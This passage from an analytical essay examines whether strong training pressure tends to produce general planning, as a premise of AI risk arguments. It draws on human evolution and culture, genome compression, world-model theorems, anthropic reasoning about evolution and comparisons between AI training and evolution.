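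Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI, objected to Pope's logic. He argued that if civilisation had developed slowly and evenly over millions of years, people would surely have taken that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI, so the much faster history that did occur must be some evidence against gradual progress. Pope can answer that this evidence stops mattering once its cause is known and the cause is absent from AI. That is correct if he is certain of the cause, but if he is only fairly confident, some of the evidence remains. Kulveit's reply is a reason to be less confident.

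Mowshowitz also used Pope's explanation to argue against him. Pope allows that progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered new training data for themselves, though he expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans. Mowshowitz thinks both closely resemble people working out how to teach other people, which Pope says caused the human jump. He adds that if humans owe their generality to what they built around their brains, that is a reason to expect AI systems to become more general when people build similar things around them. This last point is a good one, but it gives up part of the original inference, because Yudkowsky predicts general ability from hard training alone, without culture and tools.

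### People raised without culture

In the 2021 conversations, Ngo asked Yudkowsky about people who grow up without culture. If the brain contains a general planner, we might expect to see evidence of it in them too. Yudkowsky answered that their genes are adapted to conditions that are missing.

This answer is biologically sound. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that kittens that spent their first months with one eye closed could hardly see with it afterwards, even though selection had shaped the eye for seeing. A child without language or company may be in a similar position. But the answer also implies that Boyd and colleagues are partly right. If human genes depend on culture, then selection alone produced only a brain that can become a general planner when other people supply what it needs.

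Direct evidence is scarce, because children who have grown up in isolation have usually suffered terrible neglect. Some deaf adults in Nicaragua offer a partial test. They never learned a spoken or signed language and communicate with gestures of their own. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported in 2011 that these adults held jobs and earned money, but could not reliably match the number of objects in a set larger than three. They evidently managed much everyday planning without language. Exact counting, which is necessary for building a reactor, seems to depend on a number system learned from other people. However, the adults had always lived among people with customs and tools, so studying them reveals little about a person with no culture.

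### What a large role for culture would change

Premise 2 holds in a weaker form. Amundsen and Reimer both planned, and Houbolt wasn't following custom when he argued for leaving the return craft in orbit around the Moon. But a reactor is poor evidence of how well one brain plans, because much of the search behind it was spread over centuries and many people, some of whom were copying whatever worked. The wide range of human skills may mostly reflect general learning, which is a different ability from general planning.

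This is a greater problem for premise 3, which holds that searches for solutions to hard problems tend to find a general method. The Inuit solved many hard problems, and Boyd and colleagues can explain this as the result of people learning well from others and making small improvements over a long time. Yudkowsky could reply that a brain able to learn both seal hunting and calculus already contains a general method. That seems true, but it may be a method for acquiring skills rather than for choosing actions by their consequences. An AI system could have the first kind of method without much of the second.

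Premise 1 also changes a little. If selection favoured learning from other people, it favoured an ability that works on whatever those people know. That makes the spread of human skill into new domains less surprising.

A large role for culture is less reassuring about AI than Pope's conclusion might suggest. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read, including textbooks, repair manuals and accounts of how people planned things and went wrong. If inherited knowledge accounts for most of what humans achieve, a model that absorbs it might achieve a great deal with only modest planning ability. It might also learn planning habits from the text, much as Schmied thinks people learn them from one another. A model could then be capable without being a general planner, so its wide range of skills would be weak evidence that training had produced one.

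Text records only part of what people learn from their culture. Boyd and colleagues report that children in many societies learn by watching and practising, and that adults seldom explain what they are doing. Much of what a Netsilik hunter knew about ice or harpoons may never have been put into words. A model that learns only from text gets the written part of culture, which covers science and engineering well but manual skills less well.

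It also matters whether a model can add to what it has inherited. Kulveit pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 did not retain new information from one chat to the next. Pope is right that training keeps what a network learns, but whatever a model like GPT-4 works out after training is lost unless someone records it. Developers can save such work and train later models on it, which would give AI systems a cumulative culture.

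## Why a narrow pressure might find a general method

Culture can supply knowledge of physics or seal hunting only to a brain that can use it, so culture doesn't explain why selection on the savannah produced such a brain. One possible explanation is Premise 3, that a general method for solving many hard subproblems is easy to find, whether by natural selection or gradient descent.

### Routes and maps

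The essay at If Anyone Builds It compares a driver who memorises turns with one who learns the street map. To use invented numbers, suppose people in a town travel between 50 places. Each trip can start at any of the 50 and end at any of the other 49, so a driver who memorises routes has 50 × 49 = 2,450 to learn. At one new route a day, this takes her nearly seven years. A driver who learns the map needs to know perhaps 80 streets and a way of searching them, such as checking every place one street away, then two streets away, and so on until she finds the destination.

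Suppose a street then closes. If the average trip uses eight of the 80 streets, the average street is part of a tenth of all trips, so one closure makes about 245 memorised routes unusable. The first driver has to learn a replacement for each of them, while the second crosses one street off her map and searches as before. If a clinic opens on an existing street, the first driver must learn 100 more routes, 50 there and 50 back, and the second has to remember one address.

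The gap widens as the town grows. If streets increase in proportion to places, a town with 500 places has 800 streets but almost 250,000 possible trips.

Yudkowsky's argument for premise 3 has the same structure. The trips overlap because they run along the same streets, and anyone who learns what they have in common can make all of them. But a driver can exploit the overlap without planning. She could memorise one route from each place to the main square and another back, 98 in all, and make every trip by way of the square. Many of her trips would be longer than necessary, and a closure near the square would block many of them at once. Still, she could get anywhere in town while remembering little and without searching for a route.

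A need to use less memory favours a general method, but that method may not be planning. Planning has the advantage when detours take a lot of time or energy and roads close often.

### When memorising wins

A bus driver with a single route has only two trips to remember, so he doesn't need a map of 80 streets. Memorising also works well in a stable world, because the map reader's main advantage is that she recovers quickly from changes. And if there is plenty of storage, a long list is no burden. Chess programs use tables that give the outcome of positions with seven or fewer pieces, since looking up an answer is faster than working it out, although someone had to work out the answers once to make the tables.

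Searching can also take too long. Mice react defensively to a shape looming overhead, and a mouse that stopped to compare its options might be eaten. A planner also needs an accurate model. An Amazonian cook who follows custom is safer than one who concludes from her own experience that boiling makes manioc harmless.

The neuroscientist Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning* that most animals rely heavily on solutions they are born with. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of a related species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. Zador imagines two species, one that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and another that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If both reach the same adult level, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage when it leads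 to better adult performance, as it can when conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

Zador is comparing innate behaviour with learning, but similar conditions determine whether memorising or planning works better. Planning should therefore have helped early humans a great deal, since they lived in many habitats and had rivals who changed their tactics. The case is less clear for AI systems, which can store a lot. In his conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky allowed that a network might combine "zillions of shallow patterns" into a system that designs tiny machines without ever learning enough to understand the wider world and the people in it. He considered this one of the more plausible lucky outcomes, but he didn't expect it.

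Selection also has to reach planning by small steps, each of which has to bring a net benefit. The essay at If Anyone Builds It argues that they do. A spider may have only 50,000 neurons for everything it does, so its method of building a web is probably close to a list of instructions. The essay's guess is that a beaver can treat a leak as something to stop by whatever means work, and can look for different twigs if the first ones are rotten. The essay argues that if flexibility brought no benefit below the human level, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's and saved the energy.

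That shows a larger brain is useful to a mouse, but the benefit could come from a better sense of smell or from forming habits faster. The crows and apes that choose tools for later use are better evidence that a little planning helps, though nobody has shown that planning brings them more offspring in the wild.

### From rivals to self-knowledge

Yudkowsky sketches one way that a narrow pressure in human evolution could have produced general reasoning. Competition rewarded people for modelling their rivals, and they could then use the same ability to model themselves.

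He didn't explain how self-knowledge would make intelligence more general, but it is easy to imagine. A hunter who can see that a rival always assumes the herd will come back to this valley can also notice that he makes the same mistake himself. He can then correct a habit of thought instead of a single decision, which will help him with problems unrelated to herds or rivals.

Other evidence supports this path only partly. Chimpanzees compete for rank and, as Gordon Gallup reported in 1970, can recognise themselves in mirrors, so they have some of the ingredients but not humans' general planning. Perhaps recognising one's own body is much easier than examining one's own reasoning. Competition between individuals also matters little in González-Forero and Gardner's brain-growth model, although the model can't represent a change in how a brain reasons.

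Even if this path is correct, it raises a difficulty for premise 3, which requires a fact about hard problems. The path makes generality depend on a fact about social animals, that their rivals happened to have the same kind of mind. An AI trained only to design machines would have no such rivals.

Ngo asked Yudkowsky how much explicit reasoning about rationality mattered. Yudkowsky called explicit reflection "one possible later stage of the path". Before that stage, he said, training on difficult enough tasks makes the different parts of a mind work together. His example was a trader who gives five apples for something on Monday, exchanges it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swaps the oranges for four apples. Each trade may seem sensible alone, but the trader ends up one apple short. Training that penalises the loss makes the separate decisions fit together better, and Yudkowsky thought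 many different starting points led to this same result.

This makes the argument less dependent on rivals, but it doesn't fully explain generality. AlphaGo's moves fit together extremely well, yet it can only play Go. A hard task probably requires the parts of a mind to work together across domains only if the task itself crosses domains, as getting food in several habitats does.

### Claws of iron

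It is nearly impossible for selection to produce the iron claws that Yudkowsky mentioned, because the steps in smelting iron are useless without one another. An animal that collected ore would gain nothing without a furnace, and one that built a furnace would gain nothing without charcoal. Each habit would waste time and energy until all the others were in place, so selection would remove it. A planner can collect ore today because it predicts what the furnace will do next week. Planning can therefore find solutions that a series of small improvements can't reach.

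Selection has produced other ways to use iron. Beavers have iron in the enamel of their front teeth, and limpets scrape rocks with teeth reinforced by an iron mineral. Both animals take in iron from their surroundings and build it into their teeth without a furnace. A specialist may therefore achieve much of what a planner wants by a method the planner wouldn't think of. Humans were also slow to use their advantage. *Homo sapiens* had existed for nearly 300,000 years before smelted iron came into common use, and smiths built on what earlier people had learned about kilns and copper.

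The example of iron claws shows why a general method is worth having. Premise 3 also includes the claim that such a method is easy to find. The example doesn't support that claim, because selection could reach a planning brain only by the same kind of small steps that could never have led to a furnace.

### A large toolbox

Hanson has proposed that a general brain may have no simple core. He compares it to the chemistry of single-celled organisms, many of which make far more kinds of enzyme than they need in any one environment. Making them takes a lot of resources, but it lets the organisms live in a wider range of places and gives them many ways to evolve something new. A brain could likewise be general because it has a very large collection of specialised mental tools and a few simple ways of searching for combinations that work. By contrast, skeletons have no spare bones that could be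 put to new uses, and Hanson thinks they adapt more slowly as a result.

He supports this with facts about the brain. It starts with many connections and loses some as it matures, less of it is used as a person gets better at a task, and after an injury it can often do the same job in another way. Some people function well after losing half their brain. On this view, human abilities could grow rapidly without any fundamental change in the brain. People may have collected enough tools, or good enough ones, to copy one another reliably, and culture may then have produced the remaining growth in ability.

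These facts don't rule out a general method. If much of the brain used the same learning procedure, one area could take over from another after an injury, and Yudkowsky remarked to Ngo that all parts of the cerebral cortex look surprisingly alike. Hanson's proposal also includes a general element, since trying combinations of tools until one works is outcome-directed search. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how much of the ability comes from the search and how much from the tools. If most of it comes from the tools, a system trained hard on a few tasks will gain only the tools for those tasks and won't be good at much else.

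The timing of evolution partly supports both sides. Vertebrates appeared about 500 million years ago, according to Zador, and the basic layout of the neocortex existed by about 100 million years ago, but *Homo sapiens* is only a few hundred thousand years old. Zador knows of no fundamental principle in the human brain that is missing from a mouse's. He infers that language and reasoning may be fairly easy to achieve once the older foundation is there. This supports the claim that selection could easily find a general method, but only after an extremely long preparation. Hanson can say that the preparation consisted of collecting tools.

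### The genomic bottleneck

Another explanation for human generality is that genes can't carry enough knowledge to make people specialists. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the units of the DNA code. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes 2 bits to record, which gives the whole genome a capacity of about 775 megabytes. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing a single bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the genome's entire capacity, some of which is needed to build the rest of the body.

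A full wiring diagram would be longer still, because it would have to record which neurons each synapse connects. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the wiring of the human cortex might need at least a million billion bits, about 100,000 to a million times as much as the genome contains. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons. A table of every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome could hold about 200 million.

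Human genes therefore have to specify rules for building a brain instead of listing its connections. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size.

Ngo argued that people became general partly because parents can't pass on most of what they know through their genes. Each child has to learn it again, so selection favours brains that are good at learning, and a good learner can also learn things that no ancestor knew. Developers don't have to pass a neural network's knowledge through anything like a genome, so Ngo expected AI systems to be less driven to pursue goals than humans are, and perhaps more intelligent.

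Yudkowsky agreed about humans, but he said that selection for making handaxes and scheming had also produced the ability to build nuclear power. Ngo replied that this happens only if members of a species "keep having to learn new goals every generation". If Ngo is right, premise 3 fails, because the generality came from a peculiarity of genes.

The bottleneck can't be the whole explanation, because other animals have it too. A mouse has a genome nearly as large as a human's and far more synapses than its genes could list, but mice never developed the general planning that lets humans build reactors. A bottleneck also doesn't necessarily favour learning, because a genome too small to list every connection can still encode many instincts. Zador concludes from the bottleneck that evolution has compressed useful behaviour into compact wiring rules, so that animals can do a great deal at birth.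 *Complex computation from developmental priors* takes a similar view of behaviour such as newly hatched turtles heading for the sea.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how a bottleneck affects an artificial network. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and a much smaller one, the "genome", to generate the first network's connections. The small network received labels for two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the large network on digits and training the small one to reproduce the result. After this, a genome of 1,973 numbers could generate a network of 636,010 that recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own. An ordinary network recognised about 10% before training and 98% after.

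The compressed knowledge helped with some new tasks but not others. A network generated from the digit genome was slightly slower to learn to recognise pictures of clothing than one that started from random connections. In a harder test, the researchers compressed a network trained on photographs of things like cars and cats, then trained it to read house numbers. It learned as fast as a network that had inherited all the original connections, although its genome was 92 times smaller. The first two layers transferred better when compressed. The last two did worse than a random start, apparently because they held details specific to the photographs.

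Compression helped most clearly with a simulated cheetah that had to run forward. Without compression, it often found odd solutions, such as sliding on its chin. With compression, it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half. A tight limit on storage can therefore eliminate tricks that work in only one setting.

But this is weak support for Ngo's argument. In the photograph experiment, compression gave the network a better start but didn't make it learn faster afterward. The experiment was also a one-sided test of his idea, because the researchers chose genomes for how well the network performed at birth, not how well it learned. And a cheetah that runs normally has a more general way of running, but that is still far from planning.

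### Networks compress too

Like a genome, an AI model has limited storage. Meta trained the smallest version of its 2024 language model Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 16 gigabytes. The text, at about four characters per token, takes up about 60 terabytes. Even if ordinary compression made the text ten times smaller, it would still be several hundred times too large to fit. The network can memorise some passages, but to predict the rest it has to find patterns that many passages share.

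Zador uses a number puzzle to show why such a shortage helps. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 seems to continue with 10, but a formula with five adjustable numbers, or parameters, can fit those four terms perfectly and then give 42 or anything else. A straight line has only two parameters, so if it fits all four terms, it is probably the rule. The link between few parameters and good generalisation is looser than the puzzle suggests, because large networks often generalise well even when they have more parameters than training examples. Shuvaev and colleagues also mention that engineers can often delete 90% of a trained network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that training can find simpler solutions than the network has room for.

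Ngo's contrast is therefore too sharp if it means that networks face no pressure to compress. But the two limits do have different effects. A genome limits what a child inherits, so the child has to relearn what its parents knew. Parameters limit what one network can store, but whatever fits stays there, including many facts and routines. A limit on parameters favours compact knowledge, and favours the ability to learn new things only indirectly. It may still favour that ability in a language model, because nearly every new document contains names and events the model has never seen, and the model has to learn them from the earlier text to predict the later text. Even strong pressure to compress might produce a compact routine rather than general planning, as with the driver who goes everywhere by way of the main square.

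### What general competence requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment.

The theorem assumes a simple world with a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. At least two actions are available, and their chances of leading to each result never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance, so *δ* (delta) measures how far it may fall short.

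Let *P* be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate, *P*̂, whose error is limited:

|*P*̂ − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For example, if an action works half the time, *δ* is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the estimate is off by at most 0.075. If the agent can handle goals of depth 1,001, the largest possible error falls to 0.024.

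The proof infers what the agent predicts from the choices it makes. Suppose a robot has to try a door that sometimes sticks 100 times. It can succeed either by stepping left first and then getting the door open no more than 30 times, or by stepping right first and then getting it open more than 30 times. A competent robot will choose the likelier option. An observer repeats the test with other numbers in place of 30, and the number at which the robot changes its first step shows roughly how often the door opens.

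However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals all concern the very next step needs no world model, even to act perfectly, and that the probabilities of different outcomes can't be inferred from its choices. The model becomes necessary only when goals take several steps, which fits the idea that hard tasks push a mind towards understanding its surroundings.

Real agents seldom meet the theorem's conditions, so the researchers also trained an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It failed completely at some goals of every depth they tested, but they could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from its choices, and the model improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly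 at random and can't see everything. Cifuentes also showed that a narrower range of goals, with only two alternatives in each, is enough.

However, the theorem assumes an agent that is already competent at many goals and shows what it must know. Premise 3 needs an argument in the other direction, from training on a few tasks to competence at many. Richens and colleagues offer part of one. Their proof uses only a small set of simple either-or goals, so they suggest that learning certain simple tasks could give an agent enough knowledge, in principle, for any task. They also apply this to human origins. If our ancestors had to get such tasks right the first time because mistakes were fatal, they would have needed a world model, and we would not need social life or an uncertain food supply to explain human reasoning.

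This is a serious argument for premise 3, but the tasks are less narrow than they sound. Although they are all of one kind, they have to cover every action in every state of the environment to reveal the whole model. "Any task" also means any task in that same environment. An ancestor who had mastered every such task on the savannah would have had an excellent model of the savannah, but that model would have contained nothing about uranium.

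Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't show whether the agent uses its model to plan. The driver who memorised 2,450 routes never learned to read a map, but anyone who studied her routes for long enough could draw one.

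## How much a single case can show

If selection easily produces general planning when problems are hard, as premise 3 implies, we might expect several species to have it. Humans are the only clear case, and this sample of one is not random, because a species without general planning would not be discussing the question.

### Only successful species ask

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined a related argument, that engineers should be able to create human-level intelligence because blind evolution produced it. They compared two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligent beings evolve on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that intelligent beings evolve on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Either way, everyone who wonders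 how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, in which the events that produce an outcome also produce the only observers who could report it.

We can learn more from a single case when the trait is one that observers can do without. Bats use echolocation, but people could have evolved on a planet where no animal used it. Suppose echolocation occurs on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, and the two possibilities seem equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth makes the 100% figure 100 times as likely as the 1% figure. We can't reason this way about general planning, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

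### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

This conclusion depends on a disputed rule. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room.

Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were picked at random from the people who exist. Before she sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If she then learns that her room is one of the first ten, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would see such a number after heads but only 1% would after tails. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence that many people exist. She therefore starts out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, and learning her room number brings her back to even odds.

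Under self-sampling, our existence doesn't show whether intelligence is common. Self-indication favours its being common, since there would then be more beings like us. Shulman and Bostrom say that someone who follows self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence evolves easily, even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one.

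A rule that can override almost any biological evidence on a question of biology is hard to trust. But self-sampling has a weakness too, since its answers can change with the group a person imagines being picked from. Philosophers haven't agreed on either rule.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that general planning arises in 30% of lineages under pressures comparable to those on our ancestors if one hypothesis is true, and in 0.1% if another is. Suppose also that we know of ten such lineages besides our own, and none has general planning.

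Someone who forgot the selection effect would count humans as an ordinary success, which the first hypothesis makes 300 times as likely. Under self-sampling, the human case doesn't separate the hypotheses at all, and only the ten failures count. Their probabilities are:

- if planning arises in 30% of lineages, 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.028;
- if it arises in 0.1%, 0.999<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.990.

The failures favour the second hypothesis by about 35 to 1. Self-indication restores the factor of 300 in favour of the first hypothesis, which is then favoured by between 8 and 9 to 1, so the choice of rule determines which hypothesis is favoured.

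The default claim is that hard pressure *usually* produces general planning, which suggests a rate above 30%. The ten failures would count against a rate of 50% by about 1,000 to 1, but against a rate of 5% by less than 2 to 1. Under self-sampling, then, they are strong evidence that planning is not the normal result, but weak evidence against it as an occasional one. This assumes that the ten lineages were fair trials.

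### Which lineages count

The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in 1995 that it is better to be smart than stupid, and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. The biologist Ernst Mayr replied that bacteria, fungi and plants had never become smart, and that high intelligence had appeared in only one small group of primates. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, sides with Mayr. He thinks the trend appears because people chose to track a trait that is extreme in humans. An elephant that plotted its ancestors' noses would see them get steadily longer, even though most other animals' noses did not.

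This is a good argument against a general drift towards intelligence, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on such a drift. He claims that strong pressure to solve hard problems produces planning, and fungi did not face that pressure in any relevant sense. Treating every species as a trial would also set the bar too low. By Lineweaver's figure, about 100 million species have lived on Earth, so even a 0.1% success rate would mean 100,000 general planners, which is far too many.

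Animals that faced similar problems are better comparisons. *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the perception of time, reports that crows and great apes have similar abilities. Researchers generally attribute this to similar pressures, including complicated social relationships and food that varies with time and place. Marino (2008), in *Beautiful Minds*, makes a comparable argument for primates and cetaceans, the group that includes whales and dolphins. She thinks social pressures mattered more than the difference between land and sea.

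If crows, parrots, elephants, cetaceans, octopuses and the other great apes are all fair trials, their six failures favour the 0.1% hypothesis by about 8 to 1. But most octopuses live only a year or two, which leaves little time to benefit from learning. Dolphins have no hands, so they would gain less from planning to build something. If only two of the six lineages were fair trials, the odds fall to 2 to 1. As with specialist AI systems, a defender of the default claim could excuse every failure by saying that the pressure was too weak, but then evidence about animals couldn't support the claim either.

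The trials are also not independent. Lineweaver points out that the common ancestor of dolphins and humans, which lived about 85 million years ago, already had a brain and much of the genetic machinery for changing it. He therefore gives less weight to cases where both lineages evolved the same ability. Failures in related lineages should get less weight for the same reason. If some inherited feature makes general planning very unlikely in mammals, the failures of elephants and dolphins may have a single cause and shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

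### Crows, apes and octopuses

The calculation assumes that a lineage either has general planning or lacks it, but experiments on foresight suggest that some apes and birds plan a little. If two of the six lineages counted as successes, the odds would shift to more than 20,000 to 1 in favour of the 30% hypothesis. The result therefore depends far more on how these animals are classified than on the exact number of lineages.

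In convergent evolution, separate lineages evolve similar traits. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* reports that crows and primates often do about equally well on cognitive tests, though the two groups' last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention Betty, a crow that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use.

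The selection effect does not account for these cases, since humans could have evolved without clever crows. They are therefore good evidence that selection can produce flexible learning and tool use from a simple nervous system without extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about the remaining step to human planning. Slides by Shulman on the website of MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, give three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step up from a chimpanzee, crow or octopus may be very hard, or the shared ancestor may have happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Observers would tend to descend from such an ancestor, however rare it was.

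Eyes evolved in many lineages, but these eyes all use proteins called opsins, which were already present in the common ancestor. If intelligent lineages also share an inheritance that helped intelligence evolve, their number could make intelligence look easier to evolve than it is.

A crow may also solve problems by a method that doesn't extend to other kinds of problems. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which play better than people but use methods that are hard to adapt to other tasks. So crows should count as successes for the claim that selection often produces some flexible problem-solving, but as failures for the claim that it usually produces *general* planning, unless they lacked the selection pressure or the time to evolve it.

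### Time, and being first

Large-brained cetaceans have existed for about 20 million years, more than three times as long as the human and chimpanzee lineages have been separate. Lineweaver remarks that they have not built a radio telescope. Lack of time is therefore a poor explanation for dolphins' failure to do so, although it may be a better one for lineages whose brains grew recently. If each of the ten lineages in the calculation had had only a tenth of the time it needed, and success was equally likely at any moment, together they would amount to one full trial, and the odds would be only 1.4 to 1.

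The first species to succeed may also prevent others from succeeding. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool user. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) similarly concludes that nature has little room for human-like intelligence. If the first general planners always prevent others from evolving, any such species will find itself alone, and the ten failures are not evidence for either hypothesis.

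Neanderthals add little evidence beyond our own case. Even if they planned as well as we do, both species may have inherited the ability from a common ancestor, in which case they would count as a single example of evolution producing general planning.

Humans did not exist ten million years ago, so they can't have kept dolphins from evolving general planning then. If general planning were easy to evolve, some earlier animal would probably have reached it first, and its descendants would be the ones asking why no other species had. The first general planners should therefore tend to appear earlier if planning is easy to evolve than if it is hard.

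### Did intelligence need improbable steps?

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter made a similar argument about the whole history of life. Intelligence took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, and by current estimates the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in about another billion. The pace of evolution has no obvious connection to the life of a star, so it is odd that intelligence took almost as long to appear as the Earth will stay habitable. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have expected to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer, it appears on only a few lucky planets, and often late. Carter preferred the second explanation and proposed that our ancestors had passed one or two "hard steps", each likely to take longer than the time available. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the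 brain.

Hanson gives the example of a person who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The average time to pick each lock ranges from a hundredth of an hour to 100 hours. We hear about the attempt only if all five open in time. In those cases, the hard locks all take about the same time on average, even if one would normally take a million years. The time left at the end is also about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

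The same reasoning limits the number of hard steps. If there are *n* hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish within a fraction *f* of their habitable time is *f*<sup>*n*</sup>. Earth has used about 80% of its time, so with seven steps the share is 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21%. With many more, our arrival would be surprisingly early. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has probably occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This supports the default claim less than it seems to, because one hard step would be enough to make general planning a fluke.

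In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues used a statistical model to reach a conclusion like Carter's. They found that the expected times for the major transitions probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. But they began with deliberately uninformative assumptions about how long each transition takes, so a biologist with good reason to expect shorter times could reach a different conclusion.

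*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. An innovation can look unique because the other lineages that evolved it died out, or because the first lineage to evolve it kept out competitors. For example, biologists long thought that a captured bacterium had evolved into an organ for photosynthesis only once, giving rise to the chloroplasts in plants. They later recognised that something similar had happened in an amoeba called *Paulinella* about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out early, we might never have learned of them.

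Mills and colleagues attribute the late appearance of humans to changes in the environment. Humans need at least 53% of today's atmospheric oxygen level, which the atmosphere did not reliably reach until about 400 million years ago. Humans therefore could not have survived during the first 91% of Earth's history, no matter how easily intelligence evolves. They present this explanation as a testable alternative to hard steps and don't claim to have refuted Carter.

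Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that any one innovation might have had to wait for the right environment. But he thinks it would then be a remarkable coincidence that the great transitions are roughly evenly spaced, with gaps about as long as Earth's remaining habitable time. He also asks why the universe looks empty if intelligence is likely. Mills and colleagues note that most researchers who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky.

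Oxygen explains the delay before 400 million years ago but not the delay since, because animals have had breathable air throughout that time and general planning appeared only at the very end. Other environmental changes may have mattered, or one further step may have been hard. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) suggest that this step was symbolic language. A code and the ability to interpret it are of little use without each other, so they have to develop together. Their analysis suggests that small departures from the narrow path to language could push a population away from it. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why several lineages became clever and only one built reactors. The language step would also matter less for a language model, which starts with human language.

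### Which claim survives

None of this weakens the existence claim, which needs only one success, but the default claim can't rest on the human case. Under self-sampling, human success doesn't show that such success is common, and the other clever animals are moderate evidence that it isn't, unless they lacked comparable pressure. Self-indication would support the claim that planning evolves often, but it gives almost the same answer whatever the fossils show. A defender of the default claim therefore has to rely mainly on the argument that general methods are easy to find, or on evidence from AI systems.

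## Whether AI training resembles evolution

Premise 4 is that AI training, like natural selection, will tend to find a general method when it rewards success at hard problems. The two processes are broadly similar, since each makes many small changes and keeps the ones that work. But AI systems come from engineering, pretraining and reinforcement learning, while a human mind comes from both evolution and childhood. Researchers disagree about which parts of AI development correspond to evolution and which to childhood.

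### Three ways to match them

| Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of learning within a lifetime | What this predicts about planning |
|---|---|---|
| Training, which adjusts a network's parameters | Whatever the trained network works out while it runs | Hard training may produce a planner that nobody designed, as selection did |
| Engineers' design of network architectures and learning algorithms | Training | A network will plan if its design and its training lead it to, as with a child; human evolution reveals little about what gradient descent finds |
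| Pretraining on text | What a model learns from the text in front of it | Pretraining may produce a general learner that plans while it works on a problem, but forgets the results unless someone saves them |

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, as Hubinger and colleagues did. If the comparison holds, gradient descent could produce general planning, as natural selection did in humans, even if no one intends it.

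If engineers play the role of evolution, training corresponds to growing up, and children are better evidence than early humans. Billions of children have grown up under very different conditions, whereas general planning has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows. Most children learn to plan, but they start with a brain that evolution shaped, so they can't show that a different learning algorithm would produce the same result.

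The comparison with pretraining depends on in-context learning. A language model can learn from its context, the text it can use while it works, without any change to its parameters. For example, a model shown a few messages in an invented code can often decode a new one.

In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot of built-in knowledge. Patel objected that evolution gave people very little knowledge, because genes can't hold much, and instead gave them an algorithm for acquiring it. Karpathy replied that pretraining both stores facts and builds the internal machinery for in-context learning. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep the machinery, because he thinks models rely too much on what they remember.

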